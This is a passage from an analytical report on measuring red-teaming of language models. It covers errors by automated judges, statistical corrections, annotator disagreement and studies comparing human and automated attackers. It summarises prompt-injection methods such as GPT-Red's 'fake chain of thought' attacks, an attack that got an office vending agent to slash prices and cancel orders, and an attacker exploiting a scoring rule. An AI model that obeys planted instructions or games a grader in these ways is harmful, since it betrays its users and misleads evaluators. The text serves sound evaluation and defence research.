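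Schwinn and colleagues found that different automated judges tend to fail on the same responses. Filtering by StrongREJECT's flags therefore removes most of the easy refusals and keeps the harmless replies that automated judges tend to mistake for harmful ones. This could explain much of the gap between the two studies, but probably not all of it, since they also used different target models and labelling rules, and the HarmBench classifier may have an advantage on a set built to validate it.

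Wan and colleagues avoided the filter altogether. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses that two Llama models gave to the GCG attack, whatever the judges had decided, and found 48 real failures. That makes it possible to compare the HarmBench classifier in three settings:

| Study | Responses that people labelled | Share harmful | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues | Flagged by another judge, then balanced | 50% | 45% and 58% (plain requests, two models) |
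| Gao | HarmBench validation set | 45% | 90% |
| Wan and colleagues | All responses to one attack | 5% | 97% |

Gao measured 97% accuracy for the classifier, but so few of the responses were harmful that a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 95%. The classifier found only 27 of the 48 failures, a recall of 56%, and raised 6 false alarms.

Part of the drop in recall may be due to the annotator's labelling rule, which differed from the classifier's. A different rule would have changed the number of misses. On the newer Llama model, 14 of the classifier's 16 misses were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The classifier counts only unmistakable examples of the requested behaviour. The annotator counted a fake-news reply if it could cause plausible harm, and a reply about weapons or hacking if it supplied the steps, even if they wouldn't work.

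In the same data, OpenAI's moderation classifier produced a failure rate close to the one from human labels, but mostly by flagging different responses. It flagged 58 responses (5.6%), while human labellers marked 4.6% as failures. Only 13 of its flags matched a human-labelled failure, and it missed the other 35 failures. Many of its false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

Human labels put the attack's success rate at 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3, a difference that could easily be chance. The moderation classifier made Llama-3 look much worse, with a rate of 7.7% compared with 3.5% for Llama-2. The HarmBench classifier reversed the order, with 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, although that gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

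### Finding the failures that the judge missed

Reviewing every response the judge flags removes the false alarms but not the misses, as in the pharmacy's test. In the 10,000-response example, reviewers who make no mistakes would confirm 400 failures and report a rate of 4% instead of the true 5%. The other 100 failures are among the 9,410 responses that the judge passed.

To estimate how many failures the judge missed, the reviewers can label 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged responses. They should find about 11 failures. Each represents roughly nine in the whole unflagged group, so the estimate is about 100 missed failures. Because the sample contains so few failures, the plausible range is very roughly 40 to 160. Adding the 400 confirmed failures puts the true failure rate somewhere between 4.4% and 5.6%.

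This takes 1,590 human labels. If the reviewers ignored the judge and labeled 1,590 of the 10,000 responses chosen at random, their estimate would have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, compared with 0.6 points here. Using a judge therefore saves a lot of reading even if it is imperfect, as long as someone also checks the responses it passed.

The error rates in the example are close to those from a large test in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the safety organisation FAR.AI tested whether leading models would help with weapons and cyberattacks. The judge ran GPT-5.4-mini three times on each response to check whether it complied, whether it was relevant and how much harmful detail it contained. A response counted as a failure only if it reached all three thresholds. Team members labelled 600 responses, some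 of which the judge had flagged and some of which it had not. The judge had missed 23.6% of the real failures and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. It missed 33% of the failures in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity, so its raw rates would make a model's biology safeguards look stronger, relative to its cybersecurity safeguards, than they are.

The true miss rate may be even higher. For two of the four models, FAR.AI chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, 400 in all. In the 10,000-response example, a sample of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses would contain about 136 failures that the judge caught and only 2 that it missed. The judge's recall would appear to be 98% instead of 80%. Researchers can avoid this error by weighting each group by its share of the full run, but they need to know how large the groups were.

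FAR.AI's team also rechecked every case where the judge and the human label disagreed, without seeing the earlier labels. This is a sensible way to catch human errors, but it can only raise the measured agreement, because nobody rechecks the cases where the person and the judge made the same mistake.

When failures are rare, people must label a large random sample to find enough of them to measure a judge's recall precisely. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the authors. The audit used an automated judge to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found such signs in only 6. The judge had flagged all 6, so its measured recall was 100%, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere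 from 54% to 100%.

Ash had offered crisis resources in all six conversations, so the sample contained no failures by the chatbot. The rule of three is a statistical rule of thumb that if a random sample of *n* cases contains no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3 divided by *n*, which here is 0.5%. A rate of 0.5% would mean 100 failures among 20,000 conversations, though the rest of the audit, which followed up the judge's flags, found only three.

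A clean result from a judge with low recall is even harder to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined AI agents that handle customers' transactions, using a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative. A judge that recognises one pattern in five may catch nearly every case of that pattern and none of the other four, so the absence of flags is not evidence that those four are rare. The conclusion would be too strong if the judge caught a random fifth of all failures, because no flags in 10,000 responses would suggest a true rate below about 0.15%.

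### Correcting a reported rate

If a team knows its judge's recall and false alarm rate, it can correct the reported rate without reviewing every flag. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, when the imperfect judges were medical tests:

> true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

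In the 10,000-response example, the judge reports 5.9%. Subtracting the 2% false alarm rate leaves 3.9%, and dividing by 0.78 gives the true 5%.

The formula uses the false alarm rate rather than precision because precision depends on how common failures are. If the same judge scored 10,000 responses with only 50 real failures, it would flag 40 of them along with 199 harmless responses. Its precision would drop from 68% to 17%, even though it was no worse at judging. A precision figure from one test therefore can't correct the results of another test with a different failure rate. Recall and the false alarm rate can carry over if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes in both tests.

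The formula's denominator measures how well the judge distinguishes failures from harmless responses. The smaller it is, the more the correction magnifies errors in the reported rate. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's study, the denominator was about 0.81, so an error of one percentage point becomes 1.2 points. For Qwen2.5-3B it was about 0.05, and the same error becomes 19 points, so the correction can't compensate for a judge that weak.

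The recall and false alarm rate are estimated from a limited number of human labels, which adds uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge with moderate error rates needed about 200 labels to bring the uncertainty range below ten percentage points. That precision might be enough to compare two models that fail 30% and 60% of the time, but it is too low to distinguish 2% from 5%, which is often the difference that matters in a safety test.

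*Prediction-powered inference* is a newer method that doesn't need recall or the false alarm rate. People label a random sample of the test's own responses, and the team measures how far the judge's rate is off on that sample. It then subtracts this error from the judge's rate on the whole test. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula, which in words is:

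> corrected rate = judge's rate on the whole test − (judge's rate − human rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose people label 1,000 of the 10,000 responses, chosen without regard to the judge's verdicts. In a typical sample, they find 50 failures (5%), while the judge flags 59 (5.9%). The judge's rate is 0.9 points too high, and subtracting 0.9 from 5.9 gives 5%.

The human labels alone would have given the same 5%, but adding the judge reduces the margin of error from 1.4 points to about 1.2. The improvement is modest because this judge makes 290 errors in a test with only 500 failures. Lee and colleagues report a similar problem with the Rogan–Gladen formula. They tested seven AI judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected rate to beat the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

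Chen and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference generally gives less biased and more precise results than the older formula. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference gives wrong results if failures are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the test. It therefore suits a team that labels a random part of each new test. The older formula is better for reusing labels from an earlier test, but only if the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

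In red teaming, a judge's error rates often won't stay the same. Schwinn and colleagues found that accuracy varied with the attack and the target model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can distort comparisons between models, using exam questions instead of harmful requests. One judge was close to useless at marking one model's biology answers but noticeably better at marking another's. When Fiedler applied the same error rates to both models, the corrected comparison could favour the wrong model, with an uncertainty range that excluded the true difference.

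A human-in-the-middle creates the same problem within a single test. When a pharmacist tells the attacker to try Spanish, the next round's responses may fool the judge more or less often than the last round's. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't influence what the evaluators sample next. Redirecting the attacker breaks that assumption. The simplest remedy is to label a fresh random sample in each round and correct each round separately, though this leaves fewer labels for each round. The team also needs fresh labels if the pharmacist rewrites the judge's rule after reading some of its misses, because the old recall figure no longer applies and the new rule will look too good on the responses used to write it.

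### When people disagree

These corrections all treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or have some way of settling their differences, but people often disagree.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 prompt-response pairs. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103. The AI judge, a Gemini model, marked 163 and agreed with the first person more often than the two people agreed with each other. The judge's precision, calculated from the published agreement figures, is about 85% if the first person's labels are correct and 58% if the second's are.

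Researchers usually report such agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. These two annotators agreed on 93% of the pairs, but their kappa was only 0.66. Most responses were harmless, so two people could agree on most of them without having the same idea of harm.

An earlier study, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), treated disagreement between annotators as useful information. In this Google DeepMind project, 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its safety rules, producing 8,360 dialogues. Two annotators rated each dialogue on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and explained their reasons. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate rating. Medical professionals rated the medical dialogues,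 and when an attack targeted a demographic group, the annotators usually came from that group.

This matching made a difference for hate speech. Members of the targeted group judged the rule broken in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for people outside it. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could be due to chance. (The paper gives the combined figure for outsiders as 39% in one place and 30% in another, but neither can be right if both parts are 41%.) Members of the group were more likely to object to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive the user had said.

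Even with these precautions, agreement was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the ratings to broken or not broken. The arbitration rule also missed some disagreements about the verdict. If one annotator chose "probably broken" and the other chose "probably not broken", no third person was brought in because the ratings were only one step apart.

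Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. Annotators differed on whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule, and on whether to blame a chatbot that an attacker had tricked. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates such ambiguity from mistakes, such as rating the prompt instead of the response, and from differences in values. Its examples come from AI annotators, but the distinction is just as useful for people. Training can reduce mistakes and clearer rules can reduce ambiguity, but differences in values will remain however carefully people work.

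A majority vote hides differences in values, because the result depends on who the raters are. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated panels of raters for AI-generated images. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 cases of bias that panels of all other raters marked as safe. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) handles this by defining whose view counts. Three bilingual annotators who have lived in the relevant place rate each response by that place's laws and customs. They have written standards for borderline cases and can answer "unsure".

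People agree almost completely on some questions. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a test of safety across languages, two annotators agreed on 182 of 183 verdicts about whether a response was unsafe. They used the test's rubric and couldn't see the automatic labels, which could have swayed them. People probably agree more easily on whether a model carried out a specific harmful request than on whether a remark is hateful.

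Agreement doesn't guarantee that people are right, however. Two untrained reviewers might both pass a dangerous dose that pharmacists would spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators without relevant expertise may have no real basis for judging technical content, such as an answer about nuclear reactors. It also reports that people's harm ratings for the same dangerous content could differ by 100 points when only the wording changed.

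Small human errors matter most in the search for missed failures. If reviewers wrongly mark just 1% of harmless responses as harmful, the 1,000 unflagged responses in the earlier example will produce about 10 false failures on top of the 11 real ones, doubling the estimated number of misses from about 100 to about 200. A second reviewer can check those 21 apparent failures in an afternoon. Finding failures the first reviewer overlooked takes much more work, because it also requires reading the other 979 responses.

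## Human and automated attackers compared

Even perfect labels describe only the attacks that a test includes. Three large studies since April 2025 have compared human and automated attackers, with conflicting results. Automated attackers did better in the April 2025 and July 2026 studies, while people did better in the October 2025 study. Much of the conflict comes from how each study counted the people.

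### GPT-Red against 464 people

In July 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, which produced the largest gap between human and automated attackers. It specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions where an AI system will read them, such as in an email or on a web page, so that the system obeys the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier public competition, while human red teamers succeeded against the same target in 13%.

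*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training an attacker model, also called GPT-Red, by self-play, in which attacker and defenders improve by competing. Each round starts with an ordinary task for a defending model, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a harmful goal such as leaking private data. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, reads the responses and submits a final version. If automated checks find that it broke the rules, for instance by editing something a real attacker couldn't reach, it gets no reward. Otherwise it earns a reward for achieving the goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Both models learn from the result, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

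GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and training it took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained it against many defenders at once.

The human attacks came from a three-week competition, open to anyone, that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, which works out to about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. Together, participants made roughly 600 attempts per pairing of model and scenario. GPT-5.1 was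 added partway through and received fewer attempts than any other model.

OpenAI's 13% can't be the share of the competition's scenarios in which anybody succeeded. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, at least one participant succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The competition's benchmark also includes 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with a limit of nine per scenario, so participants must have succeeded against that model in at least 13 scenarios.

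The human figure is more likely an average over individual human attacks. Wallace and colleagues call it an average success rate, and say they took scenarios containing a human-written attack, removed that attack and had a model write a new one. If they got the human figure by replaying the original attacks, they may have used many that were written for other models, since only 109 of the benchmark's 2,679 attacks had originally succeeded against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red, by contrast, could practise on GPT-5.1 itself before submitting anything.

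An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human average when it wrote a single attack without seeing how the target responded. Its success rate rose considerably when it could test attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red's rate was higher still. Some of the gap between 13% and 84% therefore comes from practice rather than GPT-Red's special training. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's post states a limit on attempts that applied to both human and automated attackers.

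The scoring may have differed too. In the competition, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also had to judge that the agent's reply concealed this from the user. Wallace and colleagues used an internal copy of the competition and don't say whether they also required concealment. On the more robust models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that triggered the harmful action also met the concealment requirement, so dropping it could double or even quadruple the success rate per attempt.

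GPT-Red is probably still very good at writing attacks. In a separate test on ten data-theft tasks, it kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled. OpenAI's researchers also had it attack Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

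In all of these tests, people had already decided what to look for. Gray Swan and its partners wrote the competition's scenarios, goals and success criteria, and OpenAI's staff chose the three objectives for Vendy. The results therefore compare how well people and models write attacks, not how well they choose what to test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. If the pharmacy told a model like GPT-Red to obtain another customer's prescription, it might well succeed, but the 84% figure doesn't show whether it would have tested requests from a relative on a patient's behalf without being told to.

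### The average person, the best person or everybody

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences with several automated methods and with a competition that drew more than 500 people. In 29 scenarios, they compared the human competitors with an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote earlier attacks based on the target's responses. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. At least one person succeeded in every scenario.

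That score treats everyone in the competition as a single attacker. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. People look far weaker when each submission is counted separately. When one of the defences protected GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% of human submissions got through, but the scenario still counts as a human success because somebody managed it.

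In an appendix, Nasr and colleagues explain why such comparisons are difficult. Open competitions attract both experts and beginners, and some entrants submit the same thing repeatedly, so average results are a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do. An attempt also takes a person much longer than it takes a program. Counting attempts until the first success favours people, who write slowly and think between attempts, while counting successes per hour may favour the program. People in this competition also had a reason to keep going after they had succeeded, because the organisers paid $200 for the shortest working attack in each challenge.

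The crowd also had the advantage of more attempts, since up to several hundred people started independently on each scenario, while the search ran once. If the search's failures were due only to chance, a second independent run would raise its score from 69% to 90%, and a third to 97%. The real gain would be smaller because the search would tend to fail again on the harder scenarios. Nasr and colleagues still think it plausible that extra runs would help significantly.

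The right count depends on the purpose of the test. A public chatbot faces thousands of potential attackers, and one success may be enough to cause harm and spread to others. For that threat model, the crowd's 100% is more informative than the average person's score, and it should be compared with many runs of the program. A company deciding whether to hire three testers for a week needs to know what three testers typically find in that time, and a crowd's combined score is a poor guide to that.

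### People who write their own programs

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts to solve challenges on Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Crucible belongs to their employer, the security company Dreadnode. The attempts came from 1,674 users working on 30 challenges over 400 days. A typical challenge is to make a model reveal a secret it has been told to keep. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases when they used automation and in 47.6% when they worked only by hand, where a case is all of one user's attempts at one challenge. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

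Users chose their own methods, so the researchers had to infer from the logs whether each session was automated or manual. They counted a session as automated if it contained more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it contained 10 or fewer. A classifier and two language models sorted the less obvious sessions, and a session counted as automated if even one model labeled it that way.

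These rules make it hard to separate automation from persistence. Someone who types five messages and leaves counts as a manual failure, while automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, about 59 times the manual average of 8. People who write a program are probably also more skilled or determined. But users had more reason to write one for a hard challenge, which would lower the automated success rate. The data don't show which bias is larger.

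In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user had also worked by hand, and Mulla and colleagues counted these mixed cases as automated. Including them narrowed the gap between automated and manual success rates, because the success rate was 63.1% for mixed cases and 76.9% for purely automated ones. The mixed cases probably include many challenges that the user had already failed to solve by hand, since a user who succeeds by hand has no need to write a program. Their lower success rate therefore doesn't show that human involvement does harm.

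Manual users had a higher success rate than automated users on five of the 30 challenges, but these leads are based on very few people. On the "librarian" challenge, for example, manual users succeeded 41% of the time and automated users 25%, but only about four people had used automation. On two other challenges, no manual user succeeded.

People were often faster when they succeeded, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automation. One person obtained a secret with the twelfth message, while an automated session on a different challenge failed 613 times before it succeeded. Mulla and colleagues conclude that people do better on challenges that call for creative reasoning, and programs on those that call for systematic exploration. Their timings don't fit this conclusion neatly, because people were typically 13 minutes faster on the systematic challenges. Programs were 12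 minutes faster on challenges that connected the model to another system, such as a database. The speed comparison is also skewed, because hardly anyone would write a program for a challenge they could solve by hand in two minutes.

"Automated" means something different here than it does for GPT-Red. A user chose the challenge and set up the attack for each Crucible program, and many users probably read the results and changed the program before running it again, which is human-in-the-middle work. The 69.5% is therefore better understood as the success rate of people who used programs, compared with people who didn't. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategies and programs explore the variations. This is sensible, but they can't test it with their data, because the logs don't show who would have succeeded with a different division of labour.

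### Who finds new kinds of failure

That advice rests on a common belief that people discover new kinds of failure, while automated attackers only produce more examples of known kinds. There was good reason to believe this, since OpenAI reported in 2024 that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. The search that Nasr and colleagues ran fits this description. It tried many languages, formats and disguises, but they noticed no completely new strategy. This was their impression from looking through the attacks, and they did not measure novelty.

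GPT-Red is evidence against the strong form of the belief. OpenAI reports that an early version of it found a new class of attack, "fake chain of thought", in which the target model treats planted text as its own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained to resist GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI also reports that the automated attacker it trained against its Atlas web browser found novel attacks.

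People found the same weakness at about the same time, though. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that researchers unaffiliated with OpenAI came up with a very similar attack for a red-teaming contest the company launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found its attack before those researchers first described theirs in public, and has updated its paper to acknowledge their work.

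Participants in the Gray Swan competition were using a similar attack by late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and the one with the highest success rate, also called "fake chain of thought", succeeded in 4.3% of 13,878 attempts. That rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's 95%, because the competition covered different tasks, many models and attacks of very uneven quality, and usually required concealment as well. The label may also cover a wider range of attacks than OpenAI's does. Still, many people were trying the general idea months before OpenAI presented GPT-Red. The episode shows that a machine can arrive at a class of attack its developers hadn't seen, but not that people would have missed it.

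Human attackers also spend much of their time repeating what already works. Among the competition's most successful strategies were promises of reward and threats of punishment, which researchers had discussed for years. Dziemian and colleagues also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five groups each came from a single participant. If people have a special talent for finding new attacks, only a few of them seem to have it, so a company that hires a few testers at random may not get one who does.

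None of the three comparisons properly measures how many different failures each side found. Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks mainly by reading them. They also trained an early version against nine defenders and found that attacks on one often failed on the others, so it was adapting to each target. But an attacker can use different methods on nine models and still cause the same kind of failure in all of them. The 27 strategies come closer to measuring variety, but Dziemian and colleagues had language models draw up most of the list and then fitted every attempt into it. A new attack can easily end up under the nearest familiar heading this way.

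Even a good count of strategies would leave out harms that nobody had listed, which matter most to the author of a threat model. "Fake chain of thought" was a new way to cause harms that OpenAI had already listed. GPT-Red and the competitors earned rewards only for reaching the goals they had been given, so neither was rewarded for finding unlisted harms. A better test would give people and programs the same product and the same amount of time, with no list of goals. Reviewers who didn't know where each finding came from would then sort the confirmed failures by type.

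Those reviewers would have to discard successes that only exploit the scoring, like the repeated request in Beutel and colleagues' experiment. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-Red's methods, the rules banned symbols and pictograms, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, whose characters the checking program would count as a violation.

MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over a conversation, which human attackers would handle easily, and at attacks that use images. Wallace and colleagues train it less on both. People still find attacks that GPT-Red misses, and OpenAI sometimes gives it one of these attacks and asks for every variation. Mulla and colleagues recommend this kind of human-in-the-middle work. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red responds well to such guidance, whether examples or general advice on strategy, but they don't report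 how many more failures the guidance uncovers.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show why a developer might want more than one source of attacks. The model resisted every stored human attack from the 2025 competition. One appeared to succeed, but human inspection found a grading error. New attacks by GPT-Red in the same setting did succeed, though in fewer than 4% of attempts.

Relying on GPT-Red alone has the opposite problem, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are attacks typed into the conversation itself. When Wallace and colleagues held back whole groups of tasks and the strongest indirect attacks from training, the model failed on between 11% and just under 50% of the attacks, depending on the group. The measured failure rate therefore depends heavily on which attacks the evaluators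 choose. An outside attacker who works differently from GPT-Red might succeed more often than any of these figures suggest.

Developers are still paying people to look for such attacks. Gray Swan reran its competition several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection and other leading developers are sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes, in which people try prompt injections on AI agents as companies actually deploy them.

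## An experiment with people and AI agents auditing together

Contests between people and automated attackers can't show how the two affect each other when they work together. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had students test a shopping chatbot with and without help from AI agents. Their success rate more than tripled with the agents. But the students kept most of the agents' judgements and wording, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better attacks.

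### Twelve minutes with help and twelve without

The 71 students came from a single course at an American university, and most had never done red teaming. Each spent 12 minutes attacking the chatbot without help and 12 minutes attacking it with help. About half started with help and the rest without, so that practice wouldn't favour either condition. The researchers built the chatbot on Google's Gemini 2.5 and gave it a short instruction to be helpful and recommend products. The students looked for eight types of failure, including dangerous advice, invented product details, leaks of private data and unjustified certainty.

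Three agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, helped the student. The Scenario Generator proposed three messages at a time. In one example, a shopper whose mother can't afford her medication asks which supplements could manage her blood sugar instead. The student could send a suggestion, edit it or write something else. After the student ended the conversation, the Detector looked for failures and gave the type, an explanation and a risk level for each, which the student could confirm or dismiss. The Report Generator then drafted a report of three or four sentences for the student to edit and submit.

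The students were therefore humans in the middle when they chose the next message, and humans in the loop when they settled the verdict and submitted the report.

### Help with searching

Students succeeded in an average of 14.2% of their attempts with the agents, compared with 4.0% without them. Across all students, 51 of 310 attempts succeeded with the agents and 11 of 248 without. The number of students with at least one success rose from 9 to 32. But 35 students had no successes in either session, and 6 had a lower success rate with the agents than without. These individual results are noisy because many students made only three attempts per session, so a single success raised their rate from 0% to 33%.

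The students also searched more widely with the agents. On average, they tried 3.3 attack strategies with the agents and 2.5 without, and 3.1 product categories with the agents and 2.5 without. Part of this is built into the design, since the Scenario Generator is instructed to use a different strategy in each of its three suggestions. Students also made an average of 4.4 attempts with the agents and 3.5 without. In both conditions they used roughly three strategies for every four attempts, so the agents may have widened the search largely by speeding it up.

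As a group, the students had already tried every listed strategy without any help. With the suggestions, the median number of students who tried each strategy rose from 10 to 21.5. The suggestions would therefore add little coverage for a company with 71 testers, but could add a lot for a company with two or three. They are unlikely to help either company much with failures that nobody has listed, because the Scenario Generator works from a fixed list of strategies and failure types.

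In the assisted session, 33 students sent only suggested attacks, 21 wrote all their own and 17 did both. In a survey afterwards, 24 students said the suggestions had led them to attacks they might not have imagined, while 10 considered their own attacks more creative or effective. Six felt the suggestions had narrowed their thinking. One student reported that after using a few of them, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style."

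Psychologists call this anchoring. An early suggestion pulls later judgements towards it even when people are free to ignore it. Anchoring can help beginners. The attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted session and 4.4% in the unassisted one, perhaps because the suggestions had taught them better techniques. (The suggested attacks succeeded 19.1% of the time, but the gap between 19.1% and 12.9% could be due to chance.) But if a large group of testers all learn from the same generator, they may start to attack in the same way, which would reduce the variety that is one of the main reasons to have a large group. Park and colleagues leave open whether this happens with longer use.

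### Help with judging

The other two agents left the students with less to do. The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts. Students entered the same failure category as the Detector in 264 of those cases (96%) and the same severity in 222 (81%). They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports without edits. Reports were longer in the assisted session (a median of 52 words instead of 16), but one student said that when working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

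A bad suggestion for an attack usually wastes one attempt, and the chatbot's reply shows that the attack failed. A bad verdict is harder to notice because, if the student accepts it, it goes into the report and nothing later in the session will expose it. Help with judging therefore needs more careful checking than help with searching, but the students seem to have checked it less.

Some of this may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. But a beginner with 12 minutes may be right to trust the Detector. One student said it had caught safety failures that the student would have missed.

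Effort probably matters too, because submitting a draft unchanged took almost no time and rewriting it used up part of a short session. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of effort directly in *Bias in the Loop*, by having 2,784 people check carbon-emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct any figure they marked as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to mark them. Bonus payments for accuracy made no consistent difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

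Emission figures are either right or wrong, while a red teamer often has to judge whether a reply is harmful enough to count. The effort problem is likely to arise in red teaming too, since disputing a flag takes more thought when there is no number to look up. A testing team could reduce this problem by asking reviewers to write a sentence explaining each decision, whether they accept or reject the flag.

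### 275 flags and 51 successes

If students agreed with nearly everything the Detector flagged, there should have been far more than 51 successful attacks. Part of the explanation is how Park and colleagues counted success. They had another model, GPT-5.2, read each student's reflection, final report or both, and decide whether the student had concluded that the attack succeeded. They instructed it not to judge the attack itself and to treat ambiguous descriptions as successes. The success rate is therefore based on GPT-5.2's reading of students' written conclusions, with no independent check of what the chatbot did.

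The forms and the written conclusions don't match. Students entered the Detector's category in 264 cases, but at most 51 of those attacks counted as successes. So in at least 213 cases, a student named the same failure as the Detector, but the attack did not count as a success. Students also rated 133 assisted attempts as high or critical in severity, but at least 82 of those did not count as successes.

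So the 96% agreement doesn't show that students confirmed 264 failures. Some students may have entered the type of failure they were trying to cause and rated how bad it would have been. The same mismatch appears when students worked without the agents. They rated 35 attempts as high or critical but recorded only 11 successes.

The Detector may have raised many false alarms. If the written conclusions are all correct, at most 51 of its 275 flags were real failures, a precision of no more than 19%. One student complained that the Detector "wanted to over report", and another described false flags on safe conversations.

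The Detector and GPT-5.2 also had different tasks. The Detector looked for any of the eight types of failure anywhere in the conversation, while GPT-5.2 checked whether the chatbot had complied with the harmful request. Suppose the chatbot refuses to name a substitute for the mother's medication but promises that a certain herbal tea will make her feel better. The Detector could reasonably flag unjustified certainty, and the student could reasonably write that the attack failed. In that case both are right, and the 19% underrates the Detector.

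The students may also have missed real failures. Most were beginners, and they had no expert to correct them. The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

The drafted reports make the count even less trustworthy. According to the paper's general description of the system, the Report Generator works from findings that the student has confirmed. But the instructions in the appendix give it the Detector's verdict and explanation, with no place for the student's verdict. A student who dismissed a flag could still receive a draft that repeated it. If the student submitted that draft unchanged, GPT-5.2 could treat the Detector's opinion as the student's.

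This can't have happened every time. Only 35 assisted attempts went unflagged, so if each report covers one attempt, at least 115 of the 150 unedited drafts were about flagged attempts. At least 64 of those must have counted as failed attacks. Either the drafts often described a chatbot that had mostly behaved well, or the students' reflections outweighed them.

### How much of the gain is real

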